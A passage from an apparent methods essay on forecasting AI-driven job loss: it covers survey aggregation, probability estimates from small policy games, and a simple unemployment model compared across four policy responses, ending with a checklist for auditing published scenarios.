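Economists gave a 14 per cent chance that, of the three scenarios, rapid progress would best match what actually occurs. The chance that everything in that scenario will happen is a different quantity. The institute had reported similar answers as if they were the chances of each scenario happening, and agreed to correct this after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its regular expert panel, pointed it out.

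The way researchers combine answers also affects how uncertain the panel looks. Suppose one expert expects growth of 1 to 3 per cent and another expects 7 to 9 per cent. Taking the median of the low ends and the median of the high ends gives 4 to 6 per cent, which is outside both experts' ranges. Pooling their full distributions gives roughly 1 to 9 per cent. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results, citing evidence that this may be more accurate, and use pooling to show disagreement. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–29 under rapid progress, the range is 1.2 to 5.5 per cent with medians and 1.2 to 6.4 per cent with pooling. The pooled range is better for finding extreme cases to test.

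The experts who respond may not represent those invited. Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to underrepresented groups. They could not correct for differences they didn't measure, such as a stronger interest in AI.

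Good forecasters can also be wrong about AI. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it by then. The new survey's probabilities for AI progress predate most of the advances of 2026. Its forecasts of what rapid progress would do to the economy should stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on how likely rapid progress is.

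### Turning results into probabilities

A game's evidence depends on the number of teams, because players in the same room influence one another. The 119 people in the Viral Uplift exercises amount to ten observations. If no team takes a certain action, the rate among similar teams could still, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, be as high as:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/number of teams)

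If no team chooses a particular response in any of a game's independent runs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the probability of that response is 53 per cent after four runs, 26 per cent after ten and 7 per cent after 43. The fact that no team tried a response is therefore a poor reason to leave it out of a scenario.

If players' choices depend on their beliefs, the writer can adjust for an unusual mix of players. Suppose 80 per cent of players who believe in a lasting first-mover advantage recommend aggressive action, compared with 20 per cent of the others. If the two groups are the same size, 50 per cent of all players recommend it. If 90 per cent of the real cabinet would hold that belief, the estimate rises to 74 per cent.

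In the invented congressional game, two of five teams voted for aid by month six. A simple way to avoid overconfidence with so few teams is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(2 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) = 43 per cent

The corresponding 90 per cent range is 15 to 73 per cent. This range is for teams of players, who don't face voters or lobbyists. Suppose the writer judges that a real Congress would act in time in 50 to 90 per cent of the cases where a team does, and never where a team doesn't. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range for Congress of about 8 to 66 per cent. This slightly exaggerates the spread, since both estimates are unlikely to be at their extremes together, but a single figure of 30 per cent would be far more misleading.

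The writer can then check whether the uncertainty matters. In the earlier example of a depression, the chance of harm was 80 per cent without an effective response and 15 per cent with one. An 8 per cent chance of an effective response therefore gives about a 75 per cent chance of harm, and a 66 per cent chance of an effective response gives about 37 per cent. The writer should publish both results and say which judgement accounts for the difference.

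Running more games would improve the estimate only up to a point. If 20 of 50 teams acted by month six, the estimated chance that the real Congress would do so would still range from about 15 to 46 per cent, mostly because nobody knows how closely the teams resemble Congress. To test this, the writer could base a game on a disguised past crisis, such as the one in 2008, and see whether players pass a rescue as quickly as Congress did.

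## One scenario worked through under four policy assumptions

A small model can separate the effects of AI in a job-loss scenario from the writer's assumptions about institutions. In the model below, AI puts people out of work at the same pace in every run, and only the policy response changes. Most of the values are invented, but some can be tested against past recessions.

### The model

Let x be the number of percentage points by which unemployment exceeds its normal 4 per cent. Each quarter's x determines the next:

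next x = [1 − r + f(1 − s)] × x + d − k × c

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Rehiring: the share of extra unemployment that hiring removes each quarter | 0.10 |
| f | Demand feedback: further jobs lost next quarter for each extra person out of work, if nothing replaces their income | 0.10 |
| s | Share of lost income that taxes and benefits replace | 0, 0.34 or 0.8 |
| d | Displacement: points that AI adds to unemployment each quarter | 0.75 for eight quarters, then 0 |
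| c | Interest rate cut in place five quarters before the quarter being calculated | Equal to x at that time, up to 3.5 points |
| k | Points of unemployment that each point of the cut removes per quarter | 0.10 |

Suppose x is 0.75 after the first quarter and s is 0.34. In the second quarter, rehiring removes 0.075 points, lost spending adds about 0.05 and AI adds another 0.75. That brings x to 1.47 and unemployment to about 5.5 per cent.

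The limit on cuts keeps the Fed's interest rate just above zero if it starts at its late-2026 level.

The four cases add one response at a time:

- **A: no response.** Nothing replaces lost income and the Fed never cuts. This is only a yardstick.
- **B: automatic stabilisers.** Existing taxes and benefits replace 34 per cent of lost income, the US estimate used earlier.
- **C: stabilisers and rate cuts.** The Fed also follows its rule.
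- **D: a new law as well.** From quarter 6, Congress raises the share of income replaced to 80 per cent.

The law in case D is fairly generous. Its extra payments would cost roughly 1 per cent of GDP a year at the peak, assuming the people who lost their jobs had earned average pay.

### Results

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment after 8 quarters | 10.0% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
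| After 12 quarters | 10.0% | 8.6% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| After 16 quarters | 10.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| First quarter back below 6 per cent | Never | 37 | 15 | 12 |
| Extra unemployment over 16 quarters, in point-years | 18.8 | 15.4 | 11.7 | 9.5 |

A point-year means an extra 1 per cent of the labour force is out of work for a year, or about 1.7 million people in the United States.

In this model, policy changes how long high unemployment lasts far more than it changes the peak. The full response in case D lowers the peak rise in unemployment by about a quarter, from 6.0 points to 4.4, but after 16 quarters it has removed nearly all of the rise. The peak comes in quarter 8, when the layoffs stop. The Fed's first small rate cut doesn't affect unemployment until quarter 6, and its largest cuts take effect only from quarter 10.

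A small difference in peak unemployment can still matter if it determines whether a threshold is crossed. If mortgage lenders fail once unemployment passes 8.5 per cent, they fail in cases A, B and C and survive only in D. The model has no such threshold, so a writer who wants to include a financial crisis in the scenario has to add one.

The effect attributed to each policy depends on the order in which the writer adds them. After 16 quarters, the law lowers unemployment by 1.0 percentage point if the Fed also cut rates, but by 1.6 percentage points if it didn't. A writer who reports a law's benefit should therefore say what the Fed was doing at the time.

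The result for peak unemployment also depends on how fast AI displaces people. Suppose AI adds the same six points over 16 quarters instead of eight, at 0.375 points a quarter. Peak unemployment is then 10.0 per cent in case A, 8.7 in B, 6.9 in C and 6.3 in D. The full response removes more than 60 per cent of the rise, because it has time to work before the layoffs end.

However, Congress might not pass the law if job losses are this slow. In the original run, unemployment passes 7 per cent in quarter 5, just before the law takes effect. If Congress acts only once unemployment reaches 7 per cent, it would not pass the law in the slower version of case C, where unemployment never quite gets that high. The law would take effect in both versions only if its date were fixed in advance.

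### A loop with no brake

Once AI stops displacing people, and if the Fed does nothing, the equation reduces to:

change in x = [f(1 − s) − r] × x

Unemployment falls if rehiring is stronger than the feedback from lost spending. The loop therefore has no brake if:

f(1 − s) ≥ r

If the two sides are equal, unemployment stays where it is. If the left side is larger, unemployment keeps rising even though AI has stopped taking jobs.

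Unemployment in case A stays at 10 per cent forever only because f and r are both 0.10. After 16 quarters, it falls to 8.8 per cent if f is 0.08 and rises to 11.5 per cent if f is 0.12. The flat line therefore results from the chosen values and is not evidence about AI.

Replacing lost income makes a runaway loop much harder to produce. Existing taxes and benefits replace 34 per cent of it, and f would have to be at least 0.15 for the loop to run away. Under the new law f would have to be at least 0.5, meaning that for every two extra people out of work, at least one more would lose their job the next quarter.

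Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise find that wage insurance for displaced workers reduces the demand lost with each automated task. A universal basic income does not reduce this loss, because people receive it whether or not they have lost a job. In this model, a basic income would similarly lower unemployment by a fixed amount each quarter without changing the condition for a brake.

Rate cuts by the Fed also slow the loop. While the cuts grow in proportion to x, the loop runs away only if f(1 − s) is at least r + k. Once the cut reaches 3.5 points, the Fed has no room to go further, and the cut removes a fixed 0.35 points of unemployment a quarter, however bad the slump becomes. If f(1 − s) exceeds r by 0.05, for example, that cut can stop a slump at 9 per cent unemployment but not one at 12, because above 11 per cent the loop adds more unemployment than the cut removes.

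### What "structural" job loss assumes

The extreme version of structural job loss sets r to zero, so hiring never reduces the extra unemployment on its own. The table gives unemployment after 8 and 16 quarters for three rehiring rates.

| Rehiring rate | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.0%, then 10.0% | 9.3%, then 8.0% | 8.9%, then 5.3% | 8.4%, then 4.3% |
| 0.05 | 11.2%, then 14.6% | 10.3%, then 11.2% | 9.9%, then 7.8% | 9.3%, then 5.6% |
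| 0 | 12.6%, then 22.4% | 11.6%, then 16.6% | 11.1%, then 12.3% | 10.4%, then 8.5% |

With no rehiring, unemployment in case A rises to more than double its normal level within two years and then nearly doubles again. The later rise comes entirely from lost spending, since AI takes no more jobs after quarter 8. In case C, rate cuts slow the rise but do not stop it. With the law alone, unemployment is 12.0 per cent after 16 quarters, and it falls only when the law is combined with rate cuts.

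Even that may be too hopeful. Rate cuts lower unemployment by getting firms to hire, so if no employer wants the displaced workers at any interest rate, k should be close to zero too. Setting r to zero and leaving k unchanged is inconsistent, because it treats the job losses as structural but still lets the Fed reduce them by cutting rates.

Recent evidence doesn't support a rehiring rate of zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 per cent had found work, 18.3 per cent were unemployed and 15.7 per cent had left the labour force. Among people from management and professional jobs, a similar share, 65.3 per cent, had found work. Most of these job losses probably had little to do with AI, so the figures show what normally happens to displaced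 workers and can't rule out worse outcomes for workers displaced by AI.

The survey also shows two things the model leaves out. When people give up looking for work, the unemployment rate falls without anyone hiring them. And while the model assumes that rehired workers spend as much as they used to, only about 49 per cent of people who had lost full-time jobs and found new ones earned at least as much as before, down from 62 per cent in the previous survey.

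A writer also cannot set r from the share of displaced people who find work, because a rehired worker may take a job that someone else would have had. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a market in which AI systems and 300 people apply for jobs at 25 firms. When AI costs 70 per cent of the human wage, 94 per cent of dismissed workers find work again at some point, yet AI raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points. When AI costs as much as people, firms dismiss nobody, but unemployment rises by 9.2 percentage points because AI fills so many of the openings.

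Holding firms' behaviour fixed also changes the result of Fofanah's simulation. If firms can't create new positions, AI raises unemployment by 23.7 percentage points, nearly six times as much as when they can. The simulation is stylised and keeps wages fixed, so its figures aren't forecasts. But the difference is a reason to check whether a scenario lets firms create jobs as well as replace workers.

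### Checking the model against past recoveries

*The Inexorable Recoveries of Unemployment* (Hall and Kudlyak, 2022) found that unemployment fell at a steady pace in ten US recoveries between 1948 and 2019, typically by about a tenth of its level each year. At that pace, an unemployment rate of 10 per cent would fall to about 9 per cent after a year.

With the original values, unemployment falls in the year after quarter 8 by 7 per cent of its level in case B, 21 per cent in C and 29 per cent in D. C is the closest match to past recoveries, which happened with unemployment insurance and, in most cases, lower interest rates. Unemployment in C falls about twice as fast as it usually has in United States recoveries.

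Cutting k from 0.10 to 0.02, which makes the Fed much weaker, would bring case C into line with history. So would halving the rehiring rate to 0.05. Either change gives a fall of about 10 per cent in the year after quarter 8. Unemployment after 16 quarters is 7.5 per cent with the first change and 7.8 per cent with the second.

The two assumptions give very different estimates of how much the Fed matters. Rate cuts lower unemployment after 16 quarters by about half a point with the weaker Fed and by 3.4 points with slower rehiring. The speed of past recoveries can't show which is right, because it reflects both the economy's own recovery and the effects of policy.

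Separate estimates of the effects of interest rates are more useful here. *Aggregate Disturbances, Monetary Policy, and the Macroeconomy*, by Reifschneider, Tetlow and Williams, describes simulations with the Fed's main economic model in 1999. A lasting one-point rate cut lowered unemployment by 0.2 points after one year and 0.7 after two. With k at 0.10, the model here shows no reduction after one year and about 0.4 points after two. With k at 0.02, the reduction after two years is less than 0.1 points.

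A more recent comparison of several models, reported by Bowman (2025) in *Remarks on "Monetary Policy Transmission to Real Activity" and the Recent Experience*, similarly found that a one-point rate rise that gradually fades lowers employment by at most 0.3 per cent on average, after about two years. If the people affected keep looking for work, unemployment rises by about 0.3 points. With k at 0.10, the model here also gives a rise of about 0.3 points after two years.

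Some estimates are larger. NBER's *Estimating the Macroeconomic Impacts of Fed Policies* summarises a study of ten deliberate changes in US policy since the Second World War, in which the effect on unemployment peaked at 1.6 points after about two years. That figure is the average effect of a whole episode, so it can't be converted directly into a value for k.

The evidence therefore favours keeping k at 0.10 and halving the rehiring rate, which makes the middle row of the table the better guide. In that row, unlike in the first, existing taxes and benefits do not stop the loop by themselves, because f(1 − s) is 0.066 and r is only 0.05, so stopping it depends on the Fed.

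This correction may go too far, because the effect on employment peaks after about two years in the average Bowman discussed but keeps growing in the model. Even with the original rehiring rate, a fading one-point rate change reaches its largest effect, about 0.5 points, after four and a half years. The model therefore probably overstates the Fed's effect on employment late in the recovery.

The Fed's rule also does not depend on inflation. If high inflation kept the Fed from cutting rates during the slump, case C would become case B. With the lower rehiring rate, unemployment would be 11.2 per cent after 16 quarters and still rising.

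### When the law comes late

The next table uses the original values and changes only the first quarter in which the law affects unemployment.

| Law takes effect | Peak unemployment | Unemployment after 16 quarters | Extra unemployment, in point-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 2 | 8.2% | 4.2% | 8.9 |
| Quarter 6 | 8.4% | 4.3% | 9.5 |
| Quarter 10 | 8.9% | 4.6% | 10.7 |
| Quarter 14 | 8.9% | 5.0% | 11.5 |
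| Never | 8.9% | 5.3% | 11.7 |

Delaying the law from quarter 6 to quarter 10 adds 1.3 point-years of unemployment over the four years, equivalent to about 2.2 million people out of work for a year, and eliminates more than half of the law's benefit. Final unemployment rises by only 0.3 points, which understates the harm. Delaying the law until quarter 14 eliminates nearly all of its benefit, because by then the Fed's rate cuts have already achieved most of the reduction in unemployment.

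These figures count only unemployment, not the hardship it causes. A law passed in quarter 14 would still help people who had been living without an income, but even one passed in quarter 6 would come too late for a family that had lost its home in quarter 5.

Existing benefits also run out while Congress debates, so support can shrink even if no law changes. If the share of income replaced falls from 34 to 20 per cent in quarter 9 and stays there, unemployment in case B is 8.5 per cent after 16 quarters instead of 8.0.

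### Reporting the assumptions

A scenario writer can set out policy assumptions in a table with five columns. This one describes case D.

| Who acts | On what trigger | How late | How strongly | With what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and benefit agencies | A worker loses income | Same quarter | Replace 34 per cent of lost income | Estimate based on tax and benefit rules of the 2000s; too high once benefits run out |
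| Federal Reserve | Unemployment above 4 per cent | Cuts at once; unemployment responds five quarters later | One point per point of extra unemployment, up to 3.5 | Effect after two years fits Bowman; the rule ignores inflation |
| Congress | Unemployment above 7 per cent | One quarter | Raises income replaced to 80 per cent | Assumed; Congress acted faster in 2020 and did much less about import competition |
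| Employers, cutting jobs | Lost spending | One quarter | One further job for every ten extra people out of work, before benefits | Assumed |
| Employers, hiring | Extra people looking for work | One quarter | Reduce extra unemployment by 10 per cent a quarter | Too fast, judging by Hall and Kudlyak |

The trigger column matters most when someone reuses the scenario. In the model, Congress acts on a fixed date, which the table replaces with a rule that produces the same result here. If the shock were milder, Congress would correctly do nothing under the rule, but with a fixed date it would still pass a large, unnecessary law.

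"Assumed" is an acceptable entry in the last column, and it shows readers which values to change first. The writer should also list what stays fixed in every run. In this model that includes inflation, wages, bank lending and the pace of AI displacement, though in reality displacement might slow if a law taxed AI to pay for the benefits.

### Auditing a published scenario

Readers can check someone else's scenario with these questions:

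1. What is the scenario for? Fixed policy can be reasonable in a warning, but a forecast needs a range of responses with probabilities.
2. Who could change the outcome but never acts? Check employers and lenders as well as the central bank and the legislature.
3. Does each response have a trigger, a delay and a size? "The government struggles to respond" has none of them.
4. What happens to people after they lose their jobs? Look for how many find work, at what pay, and how many stop looking.
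5. If the slump feeds itself, does lost spending outweigh rehiring? The writer should give values for f, s and r, or explain in words why the condition holds.
6. When does the shock end? A scenario can reach almost any level of unemployment if AI keeps displacing people and nobody says for how long.
7. Do the figures come from past recessions? If so, they already include the policy responses of the time.
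8. What changes if one institution acts a year earlier or later? If the writer gives only one run, the reader can't tell how much of the outcome comes from AI.
9. Where does the story stop? An ending at the peak hides the recovery, and an ending after the recovery hides what the delay cost.

The Citrini Research memo does well on the first question but badly on the third, because it leaves out the Fed's decisions and the date of any vote. It also stops when unemployment is at its highest, so it doesn't show whether the slump would have ended.

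The fifth question is the hardest for the memo to answer. The memo claims that its loop has no natural brake, but in its scenario, according to Fortune (2026), displaced professionals move into gig work and push down wages across the economy. Because they find work, the rehiring rate is above zero. To support its claim, the memo would have to show that lower pay for them and everyone they compete with cuts spending enough to destroy jobs at least as fast as people find them.
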